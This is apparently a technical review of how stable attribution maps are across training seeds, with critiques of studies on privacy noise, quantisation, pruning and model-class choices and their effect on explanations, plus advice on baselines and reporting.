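The p-value cannot fall below 1/10 with three models per setting, or below 1/126 with five, however many images the researcher compares. The 25 pairs between settings in the five-model case don't lower the limit, because they all come from the same ten models.

A one-sided test on a concentration statistic has a lower minimum p-value. If the researcher predicted in advance that A's maps would have the higher Gini index, swapping the two settings' labels reverses the sign of the difference, so the swapped assignment counts separately. With six models, three per setting, there are 20 possible assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/20.

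Using the same seeds in both settings raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. If model 1 in A and model 1 in B start from the same initial weights, their maps may be similar for that reason, so the test can exchange labels only within such pairs. Five pairs allow $2^5 = 32$ assignments, of which 16 are distinct for the similarity shift, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/16.

### Measured seed baselines

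*Agree to Disagree* (2021), by Watson and colleagues, is an early study of this variation. As Apicella and colleagues recount, it showed that SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations can change considerably with the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Watson and colleagues introduced a measure of how separable two models' explanations are, and applied several quality metrics to distinguish variation in the models from artefacts of the explanation method.

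Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of randomness. They trained pools of 100 models. The models in each pool differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training), or in all three. They repeated this for four batch sizes on five datasets, using small fully connected networks for tabular data and a 20-layer ResNet for images. They kept the models whose accuracy was close to the best in the pool and, with four attribution methods, measured top-k overlap for pairs of models that predicted the same class.

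Overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, and similarly low when everything varied. Models that differed only in data order or dropout had more similar maps. The gap between these sources of variation was smaller on the image datasets. Apicella and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the images or the ResNet caused this, because they never trained both kinds of network on the same data.

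A researcher who fixes the initial weights and varies only the data order may therefore get too high a seed baseline, which would exaggerate the shift in a later comparison with another setting. However, Apicella and colleagues used the same seed, 0, throughout the pool whenever they held a source fixed. Their results for data order and dropout thus describe training from one set of initial weights per network, and another set might give somewhat different values.

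Apicella and colleagues varied the permitted accuracy gap from the best model between 0.1 and 3 percentage points, and the overlap between the models' maps on images stayed almost the same. Keeping only equally accurate models therefore does not make their maps agree.

The error bars in their charts show the standard deviation over all combinations of a model pair and an input. A pool of 100 models has 4,950 pairs, which gives up to 49.5 million combinations on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard deviation describes how much individual comparisons vary. It is not a confidence interval for the average, which would have to account for the fact that all these values come from only 100 models.

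Baselines also depend on the task and even on the class. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) fine-tuned 200 language models per dataset. The seed determined the data order, the dropout and the initial weights of the final classification layer, while all other layers started from the same pretrained weights. The study selected models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, kept only texts that all of these models classified alike, and explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation.

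Their stability statistic compares each model's map with the average map of all the other models, using Pearson correlation, and then averages over the models. This gives higher values than comparing models in pairs, because averaging removes noise from one side of the comparison. If all pairs of maps correlate at $c$ and the maps have equal variance, the expected value for $m$ models is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (m-2)c}{m-1}}}$$

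which approaches $\sqrt{c}$ as $m$ grows. A value of 0.7 from 100 models thus corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.49. Reading it as a pairwise baseline would make the maps seem much more stable than they are.

In the first task, which was deliberately easy, the models had to tell whether a ten-word sentence contained "John" or "James". All the selected models reached 100% accuracy, and their maps agreed almost perfectly. When Loncour and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence and trained new models, stability fell slightly but significantly for nearly all of the 80 texts they examined.

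In another version, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, and an attribution map cannot highlight an absent word. Accuracy could still be perfect, but stability for that class dropped to around 0.7. This is still far above zero, the value Loncour and colleagues would expect from random explanations. They noticed that the highest average scores tended to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced word, so some of this agreement may come from word position.

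Stability differed most between two real tasks, with more stable maps for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts (99.8% accuracy) than for models that separated French news reports from opinion pieces (around 96%). The texts also differed in length and language, so the difference can't be attributed to task difficulty alone. Still, it shows that a baseline from one dataset is a poor substitute for a baseline from another. A baseline also depends on its mix of classes. If a comparison between settings includes a larger share of texts from a class with unstable maps than its baseline did, the average similarity will fall even if the models haven't changed.

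### MeGe and ReCo

Some researchers change the training data as well. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, start from the idea that removing an image from the training data should not change its explanation much. They divide the data into $k$ equal parts, or folds, $\mathcal{V}_1, \dots, \mathcal{V}_k$, and train model $f_i$ on everything except $\mathcal{V}_i$. For an image $x$ in $\mathcal{V}_i$, they compare the map from $f_i$, which did not see the image in training, with the map from another model $f_j$, which did:

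$$\delta_x^{(i,j)} = 1 - \left|\rho\big(A(x; f_i),\, A(x; f_j)\big)\right|$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. The distances go into a set $S^{=}$ if both models classify the image correctly, and into $S^{\neq}$ if exactly one does. Fel and colleagues discard the cases in which both are wrong.

MeGe, short for mean generalizability, turns the average distance in $S^{=}$ into a similarity:

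$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta \in S^{=}} \delta\right)^{-1}$$

It is 1 if the maps never change. An edge detector would also get a perfect 1. ReCo, or relative consistency, addresses this weakness by asking whether maps differ more when the predictions conflict. It looks for the threshold $\gamma$ that best separates the two sets:

$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\; \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{=} : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta \le \gamma\}|} + \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta > \gamma\}|} - 1$$

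where $S$ contains both sets. The first fraction is the share of small distances that come from agreeing models, and the second is the share of large distances that come from conflicting ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation.

Fel and colleagues intend ReCo to be independent of accuracy, but the printed formula depends on it. They call its two fractions the true positive and true negative rates, although those rates normally have the sizes of $S^{=}$ and $S^{\neq}$ as their denominators. Suppose a threshold puts 80% of the agreeing pairs below it and 80% of the conflicting pairs above it. If the sets are equally large, the formula gives $0.80 + 0.80 - 1 = 0.60$ at that threshold. If nine in ten pairs agree, it gives $0.97 + 0.31 - 1 = 0.28$, even though the distances separate the sets equally well. One outlier can also inflate ReCo. If the single largest distance comes from a conflicting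 pair, a threshold just below it makes the second fraction 1, so ReCo is at least the share of agreeing pairs.

The stated distance cannot exceed 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5, but the paper reports 0.40 for plain gradients and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Those scores must involve some other distance or scaling, so readers cannot safely convert them back into correlations.

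Fel and colleagues tested both measures by damaging the models, adding noise to some layers' weights or training on partly wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, while a faithfulness score barely moved, which can happen because a map can describe even a damaged model accurately.

They then compared five ordinary 18-layer ResNets with five 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. A 1-Lipschitz network's output can change by no more than its input does. Accuracy was similar, at 78% ± 4 percentage points.

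| Method | ReCo, ResNet | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The gains were largest for the methods that use gradients with respect to pixels, which suggests that part of the improvement comes from less noisy gradients. That cannot be the whole explanation, because RISE, which covers random parts of the image and needs no gradients, also improved. MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++. Each score comes from one set of five models, so the experiments would need to be repeated with new folds and seeds to confirm the differences, particularly those for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

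*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the two measures and presents them as a way to find models with better explanations, though it would be safer to call the explanations more stable. If a watermark appears in every photograph of one class, models trained on different folds may all rely on it, and their maps will then be stable because the flaw is in all the training data.

### What an average can hide

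The same average similarity can come from models that all differ moderately, or from a majority that agree and a minority that differ from them. In an invented example, nine of ten models have identical maps, and the tenth has the same map with every sign reversed. The 36 pairs among the nine correlate at 1 and the nine pairs that include the tenth correlate at −1, for an average of $(36 - 9)/45 = 0.60$. Ten models whose pairs all correlate at 0.60 have the same average, but none has a reversed map.

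Reporting how often two models disagree strongly would reveal the difference. In the example, 20% of pairs in the group with the reversed map have a negative correlation, and none do in the other group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses a statistic of this kind, the probability that two reruns for the same input disagree by more than a threshold. It uses randomised baselines to guide the choice of threshold.

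Clustering is a way to look for such groups without setting a threshold for disagreement. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) trained the same kind of model many times, computed a vector of average feature scores for each trained model, and grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns points to the nearest of $k$ centres. On a breast cancer dataset and COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, high-accuracy logistic regressions and random forests often fell into several well-separated groups.

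However, the procedure could produce such groups from a continuous spread. It subtracted the average vector from every vector and scaled each result to length 1. Suppose the vectors lie along a line, $e_r = \mu + t_r u$, where $\mu$ is the average, $u$ is a fixed direction and $t_r$ varies smoothly around zero. The two steps turn this smooth range into two perfect clusters, because every vector with a positive $t_r$ becomes $u/\lVert u\rVert$ and every vector with a negative $t_r$ becomes $-u/\lVert u\rVert$.

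A revised version of the paper drops the subtraction and reaches a more cautious conclusion. Bensmail fitted logistic regressions that distinguish tumour from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The study split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and used 100 strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights, on each split, for 10,000 fits in total. Held-out accuracy was 98.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Within a split, each strength gives the regression only one solution, so the differences came from regularisation and not from the seed.

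With LIME, k-means found two groups in every division. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 within the strongly regularised group, 0.88 within the weakly regularised group and 0.83 between them. With SHAP explanations of the same fits, k-means found three groups in 56 divisions, two in 19 and four or more in 25. Bensmail now describes a gradual change with distinguishable ends and does not claim any particular number of groups.

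The two ends of the path still differ enough to matter in practice. Their lists of the 50 highest-scored genes share about two thirds of their genes (an intersection over union of 0.505). The strongly regularised models were 0.2 percentage points more accurate on average, but few researchers would prefer one list because of so small a difference. Averaging over the whole path would produce a single list and hide the choice between the two. Averaging signed scores can also cancel out a feature that counts for the class in some models and against it in others.

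Averages over images hide structure in the same way. If retraining leaves the similarity at 0.60 for 98% of the images but lowers it to 0.10 for the other 2%, the overall average drops only to 0.59. Those 2% may be the images on which the model uses a shortcut.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to find such minorities. SpRAy computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and clusters them by similarity. A person then looks at examples from each cluster. For an older kind of image classifier, one cluster of horse photographs had high scores in a corner where a photo agency's tag appeared. The classifier had learned to use the tag as evidence for a horse.

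To compare training settings, a researcher could cluster all the models' maps together and count how many of each model's maps fall into each cluster. If 20% of the maps from every model in A, and almost none from B, fall into the cluster with the corner tag, the change is easy to interpret. The method groups maps by where their scores lie, so it finds shortcuts in a fixed position more easily than ones that move around. The caution from Bensmail's study also applies, because the number of clusters may depend on the attribution method.

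### Comparing distributions instead of pairs of maps

Another approach is to record one property of each map, such as the position of the highest-scored token, and compare the distributions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) uses this approach to test whether attribution favours certain positions or words regardless of content.

They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, two language models, on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no position deserved more attribution than any other. For each of ten seeds and six attribution methods, they recorded which position received the top score in each of 1,000 test sequences. They compared the distributions $P$ and $Q$ from two seeds with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

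$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no position in common. It averaged 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, taken first over all pairs of seeds and then over methods and datasets.

Even unbiased models would not have a distance of exactly 0, because a finite sample never fills all positions equally. Kamp and colleagues therefore simulated ten models that chose positions at random, computed their average distance, and repeated this a thousand times. The observed distances were significantly larger than the simulated ones for every combination of model, method and dataset.

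The chance level depends on the number of inputs. For two samples of $n$ inputs spread evenly over $B$ positions, the distance is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{B - 1}{4n \ln 2}}$$

which is 0.08 for 20 positions and 1,000 inputs. With only 100 inputs it would be 0.26, as large as BERT's observed average. A study that compares a small test set with a large one, or keeps fewer inputs for one training setting, could mistake this effect for a difference between models.

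In a second experiment, the models learned to recognise statements about causes. Each input consisted of three sentences, and the dataset contained every triple in all six orders. If the models responded to the same sentence wherever it stood, the top score would fall on each position equally often. This even distribution served as a baseline for natural text. The distances between seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, but they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because there were three positions instead of 20.

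The same logic works for training settings, with the average distance between models within each setting as the baseline for the distance between settings. The permutation test is the same, except that a larger distance now means less agreement. One advantage is that the comparison can include inputs that the two models classify differently, but including them mixes changes in the predictions with changes in the evidence.

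Distributions cannot replace a comparison of individual maps. Suppose one model scores the first token highest in half of the inputs and the last token highest in the other half, and a second model does the reverse on each input. Their distributions are identical, but their top tokens never match. In photographs, pixel positions are rarely meaningful on their own, so to compare distributions a researcher would have to sort the top-scored regions into categories such as object, background and border.

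### What to report

The basic figures for a similarity comparison are the two within-setting averages, the between-setting average, and the number of models. The size of the shift, in the statistic's units, is more informative than a p-value because with enough models even a trivial shift can be statistically significant. The averages should be accompanied by the distributions over pairs of models and over images. A chart of the pairwise similarities would make the reversed model in the earlier example easy to see.

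Confidence intervals should describe variation over models. One way to estimate this variation is to leave out each model in turn, with all its pairs, and measure how much the shift changes. Another is to resample the models with replacement many times and recompute the shift each time. Resampling code has to skip pairs that compare a model with its own copy, because their similarity of 1 would inflate the baseline. With three models per setting, either interval will be rough, and showing every model's result is more honest.

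The number of excluded inputs matters most when the comparison covers only images on which the models make the same prediction. If models within a setting agree on 95% of the images and models from different settings on 85%, the baseline and the between-setting average cover different images. Using only images on which all the models agree solves this, but it excludes more images as the number of models grows. Apicella and colleagues found that in some pools of similarly accurate CIFAR-10 models, about half of the test images received different predictions from at least two models.

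They also recommend recording the seeds for initial weights, data order and dropout separately, because one general seed may not be enough to reproduce a run. They suggest that papers showing an average map also report its standard deviation across models, or how often each feature is among the top $k$. Inputs on which good models disagree strongly should carry a warning instead of a single explanation.

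## How privacy, compression and other training choices change maps

Six studies from 2024 to 2026 compare maps from models with and without privacy noise, lower numerical precision or pruning. None reports a seed baseline, which measures how much maps differ between training runs that differ only in their random seed. This matters most when the second model comes from a new training run, because a new run would change the maps somewhat even with the same settings. If the second model is a compressed copy of the first, the two share their trained weights, and the more important baseline is how much the maps change because of randomness in the attribution method.

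### Privacy noise

DP-SGD trains a model so that it reveals little about any single training example. At each step, it limits the size of each example's gradient, which is called clipping, and adds random noise before updating the weights. The strength of the guarantee is $\epsilon$. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outcomes of the training procedure $F$,

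$$\Pr[F(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[F(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Leaving $\delta$ aside, one patient's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 1.5 at $\epsilon = 0.4$, and of about 22,000 at $\epsilon = 10$. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise.

Manna and Sett trained a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-121 and an EfficientNet-v2 to classify chest X-rays as tuberculosis, pneumonia or normal, both without DP-SGD and with it at six values of $\epsilon$ between 0.4 and 10. The non-private models were about 96% accurate on 600 test images, and most of the private models came close to that.

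The first of two steps in comparing the maps was to measure how often they had opposite signs at the same position. Maps with more than 15% disagreement were excluded. Maps from Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, a related method that averages over several baselines, always disagreed at more than 45% of positions, close to the 50% expected from random signs.

For the remaining maps, they computed Kendall's tau over the pixels with positive scores in both maps. This statistic is the share of pixel pairs that both maps put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was at most 0.32 for every combination of model, class, method and $\epsilon$. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.32 means that the maps agree on the order of 66% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

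The sign check was stricter for some methods than for others. Plain gradient maps contained absolute values, so they could not fail it. Grad-CAM failed it on 30–40% of the images. The reported average excludes those images, which probably makes Grad-CAM's maps look more similar than they were.

Agreement between the private and ordinary models' predictions exceeded 0.50 in only about 70% of cases, which is also hard to reconcile with the study's accuracies. Two models that each classify 96% of a class's images correctly must agree on at least 92% of them. Unless "agreement" means something other than the share of matching predictions, readers cannot tell how many images the map comparison covers.

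The private chest X-ray models trained for 50 epochs, while the ordinary ones needed only 13 to 16. Chou's results suggest that training length alone can change maps. However, Manna and Sett repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 50 epochs for both kinds of model, and the average tau again stayed below 0.3. The difference in epochs is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low tau.

Retraining alone could explain the low similarity, which appeared at every $\epsilon$ even though the amount of noise varied widely. If two ordinary models trained with different seeds also had a tau of about 0.3, the low similarity would be weak evidence that privacy changes the maps. Training a second ordinary model of each type would have shown whether they do.

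To look for an explanation, Manna and Sett compared the networks' activations layer by layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two networks agree on which images are similar. They used a version that removes the similarity that comes from the images themselves. The first layers were nearly alike, but the later ones diverged. For EfficientNet-v2 at $\epsilon = 10$, the CKA value fell from 0.94 in the first group of layers to 0.44 in the last.

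They then tested whether the gradients of the output with respect to each layer were statistically independent between the two models. The test rejected independence in at most 7% of the layers. They concluded from this that the gradients are independent and that common attribution methods are fundamentally unsuited to private models.

Failing to reject independence does not establish it, especially with at most 600 images and thousands of values per image. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, the test rejected independence in all but the last two or three layers of ResNet-34 at $\epsilon = 4$ and $\epsilon = 7$. At $\epsilon = 10$, which adds the least noise, it did not reject independence in any layer. This is the opposite of what one would expect if privacy noise made the gradients independent. For DenseNet-121, the test never rejected independence, so the larger test set did not change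 that result.

### Lower numerical precision

Quantisation stores a trained network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A 32-bit weight can take billions of values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five convolutional networks without retraining them, using an algorithm that chooses the new weights to change each layer's output as little as possible. The networks distinguished pizza from steak in one dataset and motorbikes from bicycles in another.

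The study compares the maps with Pearson correlation, SSIM and the top-20% intersection over union. It also runs a deletion test, which removes the highest-scored regions first, and an insertion test, which adds them first to a blurred image. The gap between the two tests is the average confidence during insertion minus the average during deletion, and a larger gap is taken to mean a more faithful map. The table gives averages over both datasets.

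| Network | Grad-CAM correlation with 32-bit map (8 bits, 4 bits) | LIME correlation with 32-bit map (8 bits, 4 bits) | Grad-CAM gap (32, 8, 4 bits) | LIME gap (32, 8, 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.36 | 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.83 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.43, 0.41, 0.34 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88, 0.72 | 0.83, 0.56 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.09, 0.09 |
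| MobileNetV2 | 0.81, 0.75 | 0.38, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.29 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.13 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.23, 0.11 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.29 | 0.16, 0.18, 0.14 |

SSIM followed the same pattern. At 4 bits, DenseNet161 had an SSIM of 0.97 with both methods, while EfficientNet-B0 had 0.56 with Grad-CAM and 0.10 with LIME. At 8 bits, the LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0 had an intersection over union of 0.14, which corresponds to a top-20% overlap of about 25%, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

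LIME's random sampling probably doesn't explain these low values. Bansal and colleagues showed that LIME maps of the same model differ considerably when the seed changes, so DenseNet161 could hardly have reached a correlation of 0.99 unless both versions of the network received the same random samples.

Rabbi and colleagues attribute the differences between networks to architectural features such as DenseNet's dense connections. But they fine-tuned only one network of each type per dataset. The two least stable networks are also the smallest, so size could explain the ranking just as well.

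Faithfulness declined much less than similarity, particularly for Grad-CAM. EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM gap even rose at 8 bits, although its maps had changed considerably. The main exception is VGG19 with LIME, where the gap fell from 0.43 to 0.34 at 4 bits.

Similarity can fall while faithfulness stays the same because similarity compares the quantised model's map with the original model's map, whereas the deletion and insertion tests check each map against the model it explains. Suppose the original network recognises a bicycle by its front wheel and the quantised one by its rear wheel. If each map marks the correct wheel, both maps score well in the tests even though they highlight different parts of the image.

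The maps can also differ when the networks use nearly the same evidence. If both networks use both wheels, a tiny change in the weights may reverse which wheel the maps rank higher. In that case, deleting either wheel first lowers the confidence by about the same amount.

Rabbi and colleagues interpret the steady gaps as a sign that quantisation doesn't noticeably change the features responsible for the original predictions, but the example with one wheel per network shows why this doesn't follow. A crossed test would be more informative. It would delete regions from the quantised network's input in the order given by the original network's map. If the quantised network's confidence falls as quickly as it does with its own map, its prediction still depends on the original evidence. If its confidence falls more slowly, the network has probably shifted to other evidence.

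A steady gap can also mean the maps were never very informative. MobileNetV2's LIME gap was only 0.06 before quantisation. The study does not report the gap for a random order of regions. That gap need not be zero, because insertion starts from a blurred image and deletion ends with a black one.

The study also compares Grad-CAM maps for images that the original network classified correctly and the quantised one misclassified. The average correlations between the two networks' maps were negative, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05 across networks, datasets and precisions. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that a changed prediction usually comes with a shift to different image regions.

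In a two-class task, negative correlations could arise without such a shift. The probability of "bicycle" is 1 minus that of "motorbike", so the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part, so the same network's maps for the two classes cover separate regions and correlate negatively. If each map were computed for the class its own model predicts, a drop in the probability of "bicycle" from 0.51 to 0.49 would swap one map for the other. Computing both models' maps for the same class would remove this effect.

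### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole components from a network. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, expected pruning to produce clearer maps by forcing a network to rely on fewer features. They trained VGG-16 networks on American and German traffic signs and a ResNet-18 on the American ones, and removed 10–20% of the weights either before or after training. They made maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and measured concentration as the change in the Gini index from the unpruned network.

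Pruning after training changed the Gini index by between −0.02 and +0.03 across all networks and methods. Pruning before training sometimes lowered it much more. When Suwal and colleagues removed entire channels or filters from the VGG-16 for American signs before training, the index fell by 0.21 to 0.25. They still describe the pruned networks' maps as clearer, and argue that the index doesn't reflect this improvement because the maps now focus on the outlines of important objects.

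That is possible, since the Gini index doesn't depend on where the scores lie. But the only evidence for it is a selection of pictures. Measuring the share of attribution that falls inside the figure on a sign would have tested the claim directly.

The study also reports that accuracy fell more steeply for pruned networks than for ordinary ones in the ROAD removal test, mainly on the American signs. On the German signs, the two groups' curves overlapped. For SmoothGrad on the American signs, accuracy fell most steeply for the networks pruned before training, including the one whose Gini index had fallen by 0.21. Less concentrated maps thus did better in the removal test, although a pruned network may also lose accuracy faster whichever pixels are removed.

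A related study by some of the same researchers, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), did find higher concentration. They pruned a ResNet-18 on ImageNette in rounds, each time resetting the surviving weights to their initial values and retraining. The Gini index peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for Integrated Gradients, then levelled off.

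Each pruning level in this design involves a new training run. Accuracy was 84.2% without pruning, 83.1% at 10% pruning, 85.6% at 30% and 84.0% at 70%. These irregular changes could reflect variation between runs, which might also affect the Gini index. Training several unpruned networks with different seeds would show whether the rise in the Gini index at 10% pruning is larger than that variation.

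In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) compared four pruning methods, removing up to 95% of a network's weights. They tested the methods on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They measured how much the top 20% of each Grad-CAM map overlapped with the unpruned network's map. They averaged the results over three seeds but did not compare unpruned networks with one another.

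Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, left the maps almost unchanged at low sparsity, but their similarity fell sharply at high sparsity. With SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training loss, similarity declined gradually. With GraSP, which is designed to preserve the flow of gradients during training, similarity dropped immediately and then stayed fairly level. Random pruning soon made the maps very different.

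Khalid and colleagues conclude that methods using gradients preserve explanations better under heavy pruning. However, they applied SNIP and GraSP before fine-tuning and the other two methods after it, with no further training. They acknowledge that the comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of which weights are pruned from the effect of training. Magnitude pruning might do much better at high sparsity if the network were fine-tuned afterward. GraSP's immediate drop could come largely from the new training run, and measuring how much would require comparing unpruned networks.

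Faithfulness was measured as the relative fall in the predicted probability when the highest-scored regions are masked. It stayed fairly stable with SNIP and GraSP at all levels of sparsity, but collapsed with magnitude pruning at high sparsity and with random pruning at low sparsity. A badly damaged network may barely respond to its input, so masking would have little effect even if the map were accurate.

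The study links the degraded maps to vanishing gradients. After magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity, 99–100% of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were below 0.0001, compared with 28–66% in the unpruned networks, although many activations remained. Small gradients alone can't explain why the highlighted regions moved, because dividing every gradient by 10,000 would leave the top 20% of the map the same. Either the relative pattern of the gradients must also have changed, or numerical errors must have distorted the map.

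Rare diseases lost the most predictive performance, but Khalid and colleagues found no consistent relation between a disease's frequency and the stability of its maps. Their map sample is too small for readers to conclude much about the rarest diseases. It contains 500 images per dataset in the original class proportions. The rarest chest condition appears in 55 of 21,081 test images, so the sample would include only about one image of it.

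### Removing attention layers from language models

Attention layers let a language model combine information from different tokens. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 of these layers from each of five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers that changed their input least. They then used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain predictions on 200 texts from each of eight datasets, with three seeds for the methods' random sampling.

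Models tended to keep the same most important tokens after pruning. With one layer removed from Mistral 7B, the overlap of the top LIME tokens was close to 1 on ARC Easy, a set of science questions. Overlap generally declined as more layers were removed. The values for the top 20 tokens call for some caution because many inputs are short. In a text of 40 tokens, the expected overlap between unrelated maps is 0.5, and in a text of 20 tokens or fewer, the study's formula always gives 1.

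Comprehensiveness, the average drop in confidence when the top-ranked tokens are removed, often fell as well. The table shows LIME's comprehensiveness, with the model's accuracy in brackets. The task is to answer yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, classify the sentiment of tweets in TweetEval, and decide whether one text follows from another in RTE.

| Model and dataset | All layers | 8 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
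|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0.34 (84%) | 0.32 (83%) | 0.20 (77%) | 0.00 (50%) |
| Qwen-3 8B, TweetEval | 0.23 (66%) | 0.17 (62%) | 0.10 (64%) | −0.01 (56%) |
| Llama-2 7B, RTE | 0.09 (63%) | 0.18 (60%) | 0.22 (60%) | 0.21 (58%) |
| Llama-3 8B, TweetEval | 0.02 (52%) | 0.22 (62%) | 0.25 (40%) | 0.27 (35%) |

On a set of tweets, removing 12 layers from Qwen-3 cut its comprehensiveness by more than half but its accuracy by only two percentage points. Llama-3's comprehensiveness on the same tweets rose even as its accuracy fell almost to the one in three expected from guessing. Comprehensiveness could also change abruptly. Removing a single layer from Llama-3 cut its comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.38 to 0.09, and removing three more brought it back to 0.34, while accuracy stayed at 82% throughout.

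Comprehensiveness depends on the model's confidence, so it can fall even when the top tokens stay the same. If removing the top tokens in a two-class task reduces confidence to 0.50, a model that starts at 0.95 drops by 0.45, while one that starts at 0.60 drops by only 0.10, even if their maps are identical and equally accurate. Tropeano and colleagues mention falling confidence as a partial explanation. Comparing only texts on which both models are about equally confident would help separate this effect from a real loss of faithfulness.

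Agreement between the maps and the words human annotators had marked as relevant remained broadly stable. A developer who checked only whether the highlighted words looked sensible would therefore have missed the large changes in comprehensiveness.

### Changing the class of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) concerns the choice between classes of models, such as linear models and decision trees. This choice can determine the map even when the predictions are identical. For example, suppose two features are always equal in the data, so the only inputs are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the correct outputs are 0 and 2. A linear model with a penalty on squared weights learns $x_1 + x_2$, because splitting the weight evenly minimizes the penalty. A decision tree needs only one feature, and predicts 2 if $x_1 = 1$ and 0 otherwise.

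With $(0, 0)$ as the baseline, the Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ are $(1, 1)$ for the linear model and $(2, 0)$ for the tree. Both maps are correct. More data of the same kind wouldn't bring them closer, since the models differ only on inputs such as $(1, 0)$, which never occur. Averaging over seeds wouldn't help much either, because the linear model would split the weight evenly every time and each tree would still use one feature, though which one might vary by seed.

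Comparisons between model classes need a baseline within each class, just as comparisons between training settings need one within each setting. They also need an attribution method that works for both classes. Gradient-based methods are unsuitable when one class is decision trees, because a tree's gradients are zero almost everywhere.

### Whether a changed map is a fault

Whether maps should stay the same depends on what they are for. Manna and Sett wanted to use the private model's maps in place of the ordinary model's, and for that purpose low similarity is a failure. If doctors have checked a classifier's maps and the hospital then installs a compressed version, changed maps are a good reason to repeat the check. But a user who wants to know why the installed model made a prediction needs a map that is faithful to that model, even if the original model's map was very different. Rabbi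 and colleagues draw the same distinction between explaining the original model and explaining the compressed one.

Manna and Sett also assume that if a private and an ordinary model with the same architecture make the same prediction, their maps should be similar. They adapt this from Jacovi and Goldberg's Model Assumption, which says that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But agreement on one image is much weaker evidence of shared reasoning than agreement on every input. Two models can both predict "pneumonia" for an X-ray but respond differently to small changes in it, in which case their gradients will differ. Low similarity therefore doesn't show that an attribution method fails on private models. To show that, the study would also have needed to test the private models' maps for faithfulness.

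COSE (2023), a metric by Daroya and colleagues, gives higher scores to maps that change when the prediction changes and otherwise stay the same. Unlike plain similarity, it does not reward an edge detector for returning the same map after the prediction changes. It is a reasonable check if the prediction is a good indicator of the evidence behind it.

Retraining can change the basis for a prediction without changing the prediction itself. For example, a classifier thatAF relied on grass to predict "cow" for a cow in a pasture may make the same prediction after retraining because of the animal. A faithful map would then move from the grass to the cow, and a rule that rewards stability whenever the prediction stays the same would penalise it. The same rule would reward an unfaithful map that outlined the cow both times.

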